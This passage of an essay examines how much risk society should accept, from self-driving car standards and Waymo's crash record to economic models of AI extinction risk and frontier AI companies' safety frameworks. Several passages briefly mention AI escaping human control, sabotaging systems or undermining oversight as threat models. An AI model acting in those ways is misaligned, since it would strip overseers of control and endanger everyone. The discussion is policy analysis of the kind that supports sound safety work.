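Regulators also have reason to ask for a large margin because safety estimates are uncertain. Over a billion miles, human drivers in the US cause about 11 deaths, and cars that were 10% safer would cause about 10. Chance alone could easily move either figure by three. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by Science News, suggested requiring self-driving cars to be ten times as safe as human drivers, so that they would still be safer even if the estimate were far off. His standard is stricter than the survey respondents' but doesn't depend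 on how much risk anyone is willing to take.

### What the law requires

In 2017 a German government ethics commission wrote that authorities should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called "a positive balance of risks". Shariff and colleagues note that it is still an open question how much less harm they should do. Because the benchmark is the number of people who already die on the roads, it relies on Starr's assumption that existing risks show what a society accepts. The Chinese and Korean respondents contradicted that assumption. The standard also allows a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver, even though a typical sober driver might be safer than that car.

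Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher bar. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. British law already uses almost the same phrase to define careless driving, so the Act holds machines to the standard that courts expect of people. That standard reflects what road users may demand of one another rather than how much risk the median person would accept. In the example with drunk drivers, a car that matched a typical sober driver would be about 28% safer than average, far short of four to five times as safe.

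The Act gives no figure, so much of the standard depends on the safety principles. The government asked for evidence on them in 2025, and the Act requires ministers to consult organisations that represent road users, businesses and road safety interests. As with Britain's nuclear limits, officials choose the standard, though the public can influence it through consultation.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and applies in countries including Britain, Germany and Japan. It forbids the system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To define "preventable", the regulation includes a model of a skilled driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If another car cuts in while travelling 20 km/h more slowly, the model driver needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a crash, so the system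 is required to prevent one only if the gap is larger. The officials and engineers who chose the reaction times therefore decided which crashes to tolerate. The test covers one situation at a time, so it doesn't directly limit the total number of deaths.

US federal law has no comparable benchmark. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover features such as brakes and lights, not how well a computer drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration makes companies report crashes, and can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Some states, such as California, also require permits. Otherwise, developers decide when a car is ready based on their own risk tolerance, though the threat of recalls and lawsuits gives them a reason to be careful.

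The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that House members proposed in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the car is safe enough. It would also let each manufacturer put up to 90,000 vehicles a year on the road without standard controls such as a steering wheel, up from 2,500. A safety case would show regulators the level of risk, but the company would still choose that level. Many people seem to want more than that. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

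### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes a comparison of its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first two rows below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Times as safe |
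|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 19 |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 5.6 |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 13 |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 7 |
| Injury in a crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 5 |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 1.9 |

On most of these measures, Waymo's cars exceed the four- to fivefold improvement in safety that respondents in China and South Korea asked for. The exception is rear-end collisions, which the company counts regardless of fault, so they include cases where a human driver ran into a Waymo.

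Waymo produced the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal law requires, and other researchers can download the data. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and leaves out freeways. It adjusts for where in each city the cars drive but not for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. If sober drivers' rate of injury crashes were 72% of the average, as in the earlier example for fatal crashes, Waymo would still be about four times as safe as they are, which would comfortably meet the British standard.

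But the respondents' standard was about deaths, and there is much less evidence on those. At the national average, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had caused none, cars no safer than human drivers would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

The record also suggests that if a stricter rule had kept the cars off the road and average human drivers had covered the same miles, there would have been about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing one such crash about every eight days, so a year's suspension would have allowed about 46. Both figures are probably too high, because robotaxis drive some miles empty and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed home.

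Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each software release, using its own approval guidelines and safety case rather than these figures. Its good safety record therefore shows that a company's internal standard can turn out to be stricter than the public's, but not that other companies will choose an equally strict one.

### Does experience make people more tolerant?

If people became more tolerant of self-driving cars as they got used to them, a limit based on surveys from before the cars' launch would soon be out of date. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. By June, Waymo's cars had driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles, one of its largest markets. Yet *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 county residents surveyed that spring had used a driverless taxi service during the period the question covered. Most doubted that such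 services were safe, so seeing the cars on the street has evidently not been enough to reassure them.

National figures are mixed. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, reports that Americans may be warming to the cars. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that their impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, even as they became more willing to consider using it. Both can be true, since a person can dislike a company and still want a cheap ride home. But an official who looked only at bookings would conclude that the public was becoming more tolerant, and might conclude the opposite from impressions alone.

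In Britain, where people have had less contact with self-driving cars, 73% are uneasy about them, the highest share in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners are uncomfortable too, but they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Their discomfort may therefore fade as the technology improves, even if their risk tolerance stays the same.

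Riding in the cars might reassure people more than seeing them, but it provides little evidence of whether they are safer than human drivers. Someone who takes 100 trips of five miles travels 500 miles. At Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, the chance of a serious crash over that distance is about 0.01%. Even if the car were ten times as dangerous as a human driver, the passenger would have a 99.9% chance of avoiding a serious crash.

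Comparing riders with other people wouldn't settle the matter either, because bolder people are probably more likely to try a robotaxi. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after the cars arrived in their city, and ask separately how risky they think the cars are and how much risk they would accept.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Passengers can refuse to ride in a self-driving car, but the car also poses a risk to pedestrians and others who never had that choice. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo didn't start that accident, but the collision involved someone who wasn't riding in it.

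A positive balance of risks doesn't guarantee that these third parties are better off. Suppose that over a given distance, human drivers kill eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians, and self-driving cars would kill two occupants and three pedestrians. Total deaths fall by half, but pedestrians face 50% more risk so that people in cars can be safer. The German commission partly anticipated this problem by ruling that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. In 2020 a European Commission expert group went further and proposed that self-driving cars should not put any category of road user at greater risk than conventional driving does.

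Comparisons per mile leave out the amount of traffic, which also matters to third parties. A pedestrian's risk is roughly the crash rate per mile multiplied by the number of miles that cars drive nearby. If cars become 10% safer but cheap robotaxis increase traffic by 11%, the pedestrian gains nothing. With Waymo's record, traffic would have to increase about thirteenfold to cancel the benefit. Requiring cars to be several times safer than human drivers would therefore protect pedestrians against increases in traffic that would cancel out a 10% improvement.

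If Waymo's figures hold elsewhere, even a very cautious pedestrian should prefer its cars to human drivers, so the most-averse standard would favour deployment. A pedestrian who distrusts the figures could still object. So could one who worries about a software fault or cyberattack affecting thousands of cars at once, since human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same time.

### Who is the car acting for?

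Passengers think about their own trip, while regulators have to think about millions. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma argues that this difference affects how a self-driving car should treat risk. Her "moral proxy problem" is the question of whether the car acts for its user, much as if the user were driving, or for the designers and regulators who control many cars at once.

In Thoma's example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in a car coming up from behind. Its own passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes, so a risk-neutral car would change lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing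 two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

A designer has to settle many such cases at once. Across 100,000 independent cases, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is about 0.7%. Staying in the lane is therefore almost certain to cause more deaths overall, so Thoma concludes that the designer, who is responsible for all the cars, should make them risk-neutral.

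She sees drawbacks to both options. If cars act for their users, they could have adjustable risk settings, which would respect reasonable disagreement about risk. If a user's attitude to risk were unknown, the designer could choose the most cautious reasonable setting, as Buchak proposes for choices on behalf of others. But the designer would then knowingly accept more deaths overall. If cars act for designers or regulators, fewer people die, but users must live with decisions they would not have made, and companies or governments gain control over choices that drivers used to make. The two sides also can't simply share responsibility, since each could be blamed for a decision that made sense only from the other's point of view.

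In the lane-changing example, the user's claim seems weak because the people in danger are all strangers. The pedestrian faces a 0.3% risk if the car stays in its lane, and each of the two people in the other car faces a 0.1% risk if it changes lanes. Changing lanes therefore reduces both the expected deaths and the highest risk any one person bears. A user's dislike of killing two people at once is a poor reason to expose the pedestrian to three times the risk that each person in the other car would face. The user's attitude should count for more when the risk falls on the user, as in a choice between a fast route and a slightly safer one.

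The case for risk neutrality also relies on the 100,000 outcomes being independent, but cars with the same software may share the same error. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the risk of a fatal crash when changing lanes is only 0.05%, but there is a 5% chance that a flaw in the software makes it 1.05%. The average risk is still 0.1% and the expected number of deaths is still 200, but there is now a 5% chance that changing lanes will kill about 2,100 people, compared with about 300 for staying in the lane. Repeating the decision no longer makes the better result almost certain, because every car has the flaw or none does. A regulator could then reasonably be risk-averse too, and insist on a gradual rollout that would reveal the flaw before it killed many people.

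## Does the answer change when the harm could be global and irreversible?

If engineers find a flaw in a robotaxi's software, the company can take its cars off the road, and a regulator can use the crash record of the first thousand cars to help decide about the next thousand. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, so researchers have to rely on models to estimate what chance of it would be acceptable. Their answers range from almost zero to 97%, and much of that range comes from a few assumptions about how people value money, years of life and future generations.

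### Growth against a yearly chance of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, studies an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Each year the AI runs, consumption (the goods and services each person uses) grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). A planner chooses T to maximize people's expected utility. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

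The planner should keep the AI running as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ [u′(c) × c]

Here u(c) is the utility of living with consumption c, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the US at about $250,000, and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. He assumes the AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. The planner would therefore start the AI only if the yearly chance of extinction were below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

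As people get richer, they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them, so v rises until the planner stops the AI. If δ is 1%, that happens when v reaches 10. How soon it does depends on γ, the curvature of utility:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), if γ > 1

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. Jones sets today's American consumption to 1 and chooses ū so that v is 6 today. With γ = 1, v equals 6 + log c and reaches 10 only when people are about 55 (e⁴) times as rich as today. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when people are 57% richer than today.

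| γ | Consumption grows by a factor of | Years of running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts the AI in any of these cases. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", so the table is useful mainly for showing how much the results depend on γ.

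A γ of 1 means that every doubling of income is equally valuable, however rich people are. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. Life with unlimited wealth would then be worth only a sixth more than life today. If the alternative were to stay at today's income forever, the planner would accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction to get unlimited wealth.

### Why longer lives count for more than higher incomes

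Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction when people first use the AI. Without it, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The AI either raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite at once, and it may also halve the death rate. These are the highest chances of extinction that the planner would accept:

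| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With infinite consumption and an unchanged death rate, raising γ from about 1 to 3 lowers the limit 36-fold. The model in *The Economics of p(doom)* shows the same pattern for an extinction risk that builds up as the economy grows. When the curvature is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast the economy grows.

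Longer lives raise the limit on acceptable risk because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. Jones's planner discounts the future at the death rate plus 1%, which comes to 2% a year without AI and 1.5% if AI halves the death rate. If consumption stayed constant, the lower rate would make the future worth a third more (2 ÷ 1.5). That alone would justify up to a 25% chance of extinction, whatever the value of γ.

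The curvature γ describes how quickly extra income loses value. Buchak treats this as separate from risk attitude, so a planner could be cautious in both ways. If the planner also used her function r(p) = p²·⁵, the 7.1% limit in the table would fall to about 2.9%.

Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people would treat the two differently, which could lower the limits. In industrial safety terms, the model accounts for individual risk but not for any special concern about societal risk.

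In Jones's model, a planner who gives more weight to future generations is stricter only if the AI doesn't lengthen lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the limit on acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ = 3 falls from 2.6% to 0.9%, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

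The 91% figure applies only if the choice is between AI now and AI never. Suppose researchers could make the AI much safer within a century. If we waited, people who died in that century would miss out on longer lives, but everyone born later could still have them. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk is falling. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of his model for non-economists, allows for pauses, and its corrected results from August 2025 include cases in which a pause is the best choice.

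### Bostrom's surgery patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, might cure the diseases of old age.

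Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, and his later models allow people to wait while safety research reduces the danger. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. Discounting can matter even more. If safety research makes no progress, a 50% risk is worth taking immediately without discounting, but never worth taking if people discount future years at 3%.

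For many settings, Bostrom favours developing the technology quickly, followed by a pause of months or a few years before deployment, during which researchers can test the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could make matters worse, for instance by driving the work underground.

People's risk attitudes also affect these results. Suppose someone values L remaining years at L^(1−γ), where γ is now the curvature for years of life, not income. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Someone with that curvature would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, and up to a 93% chance to extend it from 40 years to 1,400. With a curvature of 0.9, they would accept only 7% and 30% for the same gains.

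In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people want more than extra years of life for themselves, because they also want their children to live well and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's perspective on its own, but that it may be one part of a more complex view.

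The surgery comparison is also limited as a guide to choosing a threshold, because a heart patient decides only for themselves, like the patients who could refuse the weight-loss implant. Launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused it.

### The old, the young, the rich and the poor

Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict. People with few years left to live lose less if the launch goes wrong, and they may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. The table applies his simple formula to people with different life expectancies.

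| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking if it gives everyone 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking if it adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 67% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 25% |

Age hardly affects how much risk a group would accept if the gain is enormous, but if the gain is modest, the oldest group would accept more than twice the risk the youngest would.

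Income has a similar effect in Jones's first model. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, someone with the average American's consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of 1.7%, someone with half that consumption would accept 4%, and someone with twice as much would accept 0.8%. As with Eva and Finn, the poorer person accepts more risk because they need the money more, and doesn't necessarily mind danger less. The formula is a poor guide to tolerance in the poorest countries because it breaks down below about $11,000 a year, where it makes a year of life worth less than a year's consumption.

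Bostrom argues that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore tend to launch earlier. But people's opinions may not follow these interests. An old person may prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake, and polls on AI found no consistent pattern in which age groups are more cautious. Bostrom also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. People who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. A regulator could easily make the same mistake by assuming that the old and ill would gladly take risks.

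Self-interest could also distort a developer's decision. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An executive who thought only about living longer might launch a system earlier than is good for everyone else.

### What each standard would require

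In these models, the most risk-averse people are young, healthy and comfortable. The most-averse standard would let them make the sick wait for treatments and the poor wait for higher incomes. An absolute veto on extinction risk might also rule out every option. If stopping AI left humanity more exposed to an engineered pandemic, for example, both stopping and continuing would carry some chance of extinction. Buchak's default principle avoids the veto, but if Mogensen is right, a regulator can't apply the principle to people who would exist only if humanity survived.

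The best available evidence on the median standard is the Australian survey, in which half of the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe even though the benefits included 20 more years of life. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, a planner who maximised life expectancy would accept a 33% risk for the extra years alone. The respondents may have cared about more than their own lifespans or doubted the benefits.

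The threshold also depends on whose median tolerance the regulator uses. Everyone in the world would bear the risk, and most people are much poorer than Australians. If Jones's model is right about income, the world's median tolerance could be higher than Australia's. Even a worldwide poll would leave out future generations, who could greatly outnumber people alive today.

Revealed preference provides almost no evidence of how much global, irreversible risk people would accept, because nobody can move away from the risk or pay for a safer world. The wage studies don't help much either, because people may feel differently about a risk to their families and everyone they know than about a risk to themselves at work.

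Compensation can't solve the problem either. Nobody would be alive to receive it after extinction, so a developer would have to pay in advance. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the developer would owe each person $142,000 for a 1% risk of extinction, or more than a thousand trillion dollars for 8 billion people.

### One in 100 million

Some AI researchers propose limits far below those in the economic models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants developers to show before deployment that the risk of losing control of an AI is below a fixed threshold. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell argued people accept a 1-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards, and that he suggested a limit of 1 in 100 million for extinction from AI. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent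 AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he used 1 in 10 million as the meltdown figure and proposed a limit between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion for extinction.

Both of Russell's meltdown figures are much stricter than the American objective for reactor core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. How much stricter the limit for extinction should be is also a matter of judgement, since extinction could be millions of times more harmful than a meltdown but its limit is only 10 to 100 times stricter. If regulators extended the American formula for gas plants to 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 8 trillion.

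As a limit on individual risk, however, 1 in 100 million is very strict. It is a hundredth of the risk that British regulators call broadly acceptable, and at the US value of a statistical life, eliminating it would be worth 14 cents a year per person. A planner who considered only each living person's chance of death would accept a much higher risk in return for large benefits. Defending Russell's limit therefore requires giving special weight to something else, such as the loss of all future generations.

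By any of these calculations, current estimates are far above the limit. Koch reports that Russell said some AI company heads put the extinction risk at nearly 1 in 10, which is 10 million times too high. In the interview, Russell said that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The two statements are compatible if the smaller factor compares yearly risks. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times a limit of 1 in 100 million. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell has also asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

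Max Tegmark of MIT and three of his students want companies to calculate the Compton constant, the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark estimates this probability at 90% for a highly advanced AI. The constant is named after the physicist Arthur Compton. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Compton said in 1959 he had approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculate the constant together, it will create political pressure for safety, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

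Compton's figure was for one test. If AI companies treated it as a limit for each new model, thirty releases could carry a total risk of 1 in 100,000. A limit on extinction risk would therefore have to cover all developers' systems together.

### Are the estimates good enough to compare with a limit?

Compton could estimate the risk from the physics of fusion, but nobody has comparable equations for an AI that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that putting numbers on speculation about this risk makes it look more rigorous than it is. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, adds that people who quote these probabilities don't define the hazard precisely. "AI" covers many systems, and it isn't clear which outcomes would be as bad as extinction.

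Estimates from people who know the field differ widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried to be, but wants more people to think about it because the stakes are so high. Lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

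In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

The effect of unreliable risk estimates depends on who has the burden of proof. Uncertainty keeps a system off the market if the developer must show that the risk is below 1 in 100 million, as Russell proposes, but lets the developer go ahead if a government must show that the risk is above the limit. A rule can require developers to show that a risk is low without demanding certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, but *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on their book's website, explains that they don't ask for a literal proof of safety, which is probably impossible.

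Errors also matter less when the estimates are far from the limit. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year. Even if that estimate were 100,000 times too high, the true risk would be 1 in 10 million a year, still ten times Russell's limit. But an error of a factor of three could change whether a system appears to meet Jones's limit of 4.9%. Unreliable estimates therefore make it harder to decide whether to stop a system under a lenient limit than under a strict one. If a developer instead has to show that a system is safe enough, strict limits are harder to apply, because no current method could establish a risk as low as 1 in 100 million.

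## Who sets the limit for frontier AI today?

Companies that build frontier AI still set most of their own limits, and they rarely express them as probabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would explain when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", according to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit. In the most extreme circumstances, if safeguards couldn't keep a risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

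The companies also promised to take advice on their thresholds from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate". A company could keep that promise without consulting any member of the public. The UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Companies moved faster than governments, and twelve had published frameworks by December 2025.

### What the companies treat as unacceptable

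Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four capability thresholds, which cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on heavily, and the automation of research. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. It gives no figure for "significantly". If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, readers could disagree about whether the increase was significant, because the risk would have doubled but risen by only 0.01 percentage points.

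The threshold for automated research has been especially hard to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain, or two years' progress in one. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the doubling refers to the overall pace of progress. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would look normal and the model would stay under the threshold.

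Anthropic's reason is that such a trend may well continue without speeding up. That is plausible, but someone still has to judge what the pace would have been without AI. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High or Critical model, and also while it develops a Critical one.

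In September 2026 OpenAI announced Astra, its first Critical model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release Astra, but first it had to strengthen its safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. That judgement reflects the company's risk tolerance, which the framework doesn't state as a probability.

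The limit itself can also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level. New evidence can be a good reason to revise a limit, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies record and justify their changes.

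Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, relies on "critical capability levels". At these levels, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or by undermining human control.

All three frameworks focus on very large harms. The email agent's 0.3% yearly chance of leaking personal records would fall far below their thresholds, even if a tenant would accept almost none of that risk. Companies handle smaller harms through other policies, such as rules for users, which don't require them to state a risk tolerance either.

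### Who decides, and whom they consult

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide. In all three companies, the people who decide also benefit from a release, which is a warning sign in Hansson's method of ethical risk analysis.

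Outside experts gained more access during 2026. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can now demand an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has to commission a review if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but can't stop a release. OpenAI has let assessors from four organisations examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

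These experts can correct a company's beliefs about risk, but they can't tell it how much risk the public will accept. If an assessor confirmed that the email agent had a 0.3% chance of a serious leak, the company would have a better estimate but would still decide without considering the tenants' limit of 0.1%.

SaferAI's December 2025 assessment of company frameworks scored twelve developers on 65 criteria, including whether they had consulted the public or regulators about their risk tolerance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. SaferAI also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance. Companies could therefore improve their governance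 a great deal by copying one another, but none has a good method for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a firm that consulted regulators privately might get no credit for it. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, but the new policy has no step for asking the people exposed to the risk how much they would accept, so the main finding probably still holds.

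### Proposals to borrow or design a limit

*Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper by Bill Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares British government guidance with Anthropic's policy. It recommends that AI companies define risk thresholds that outsiders can verify, and base them on the risks that society tolerates from other industries.

For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, the British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 100,000 times as high as the Swiss limit. A developer that could choose which industry and country to copy could set its limit almost as freely as if it made up the number.

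Borrowed limits also need a rule for dividing the risk among developers. If ten companies each run a model with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of such an accident, the public faces a total yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000, the most the British rule would permit from a single source. To keep the total at 1 in 100,000, a regulator would have to hold each company to 1 in a million or let the companies trade shares of a common risk budget.

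In 2025, Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to the Seoul commitments with *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They advise developers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data are scarce and capabilities change quickly. They cover eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which the leading companies' frameworks largely leave out.

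They also recommend a margin of safety. If the true risk could be ten times the estimate, a developer with a limit of 1 in 10,000 should release a model only when the estimate is below 1 in 100,000. This is a sensible way to deal with poor estimates, but it requires another judgement, about how large the margin should be. A developer that allows for a hundredfold error needs an estimate below 1 in a million under the same limit.

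### Does the law set the level?

Most existing frontier AI law lets developers set their own risk limits but requires them to write those limits down and follow them. Nuclear and aviation regulators, by contrast, usually set the limit themselves. Legislators built frontier AI law on frameworks that companies had already written. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

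The EU comes closest to requiring a written risk tolerance. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice published in 2025. Signatories must set criteria in advance, normally measurable tiers of capability, for judging whether each systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models) is acceptable. They must also allow a safety margin, justify their choices and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria. The developer therefore sets the level, although the EU's AI Office can challenge it. The European Commission can also restrict or recall a model it considers too dangerous, so a public authority makes the final decision in serious cases.

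SB 53 requires frontier developers in California with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not set an acceptable probability for these harms. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, which is less than 0.2% of their yearly revenue. Violations are also easier to detect when a company sets a precise limit than when it promises to keep risk "acceptable".

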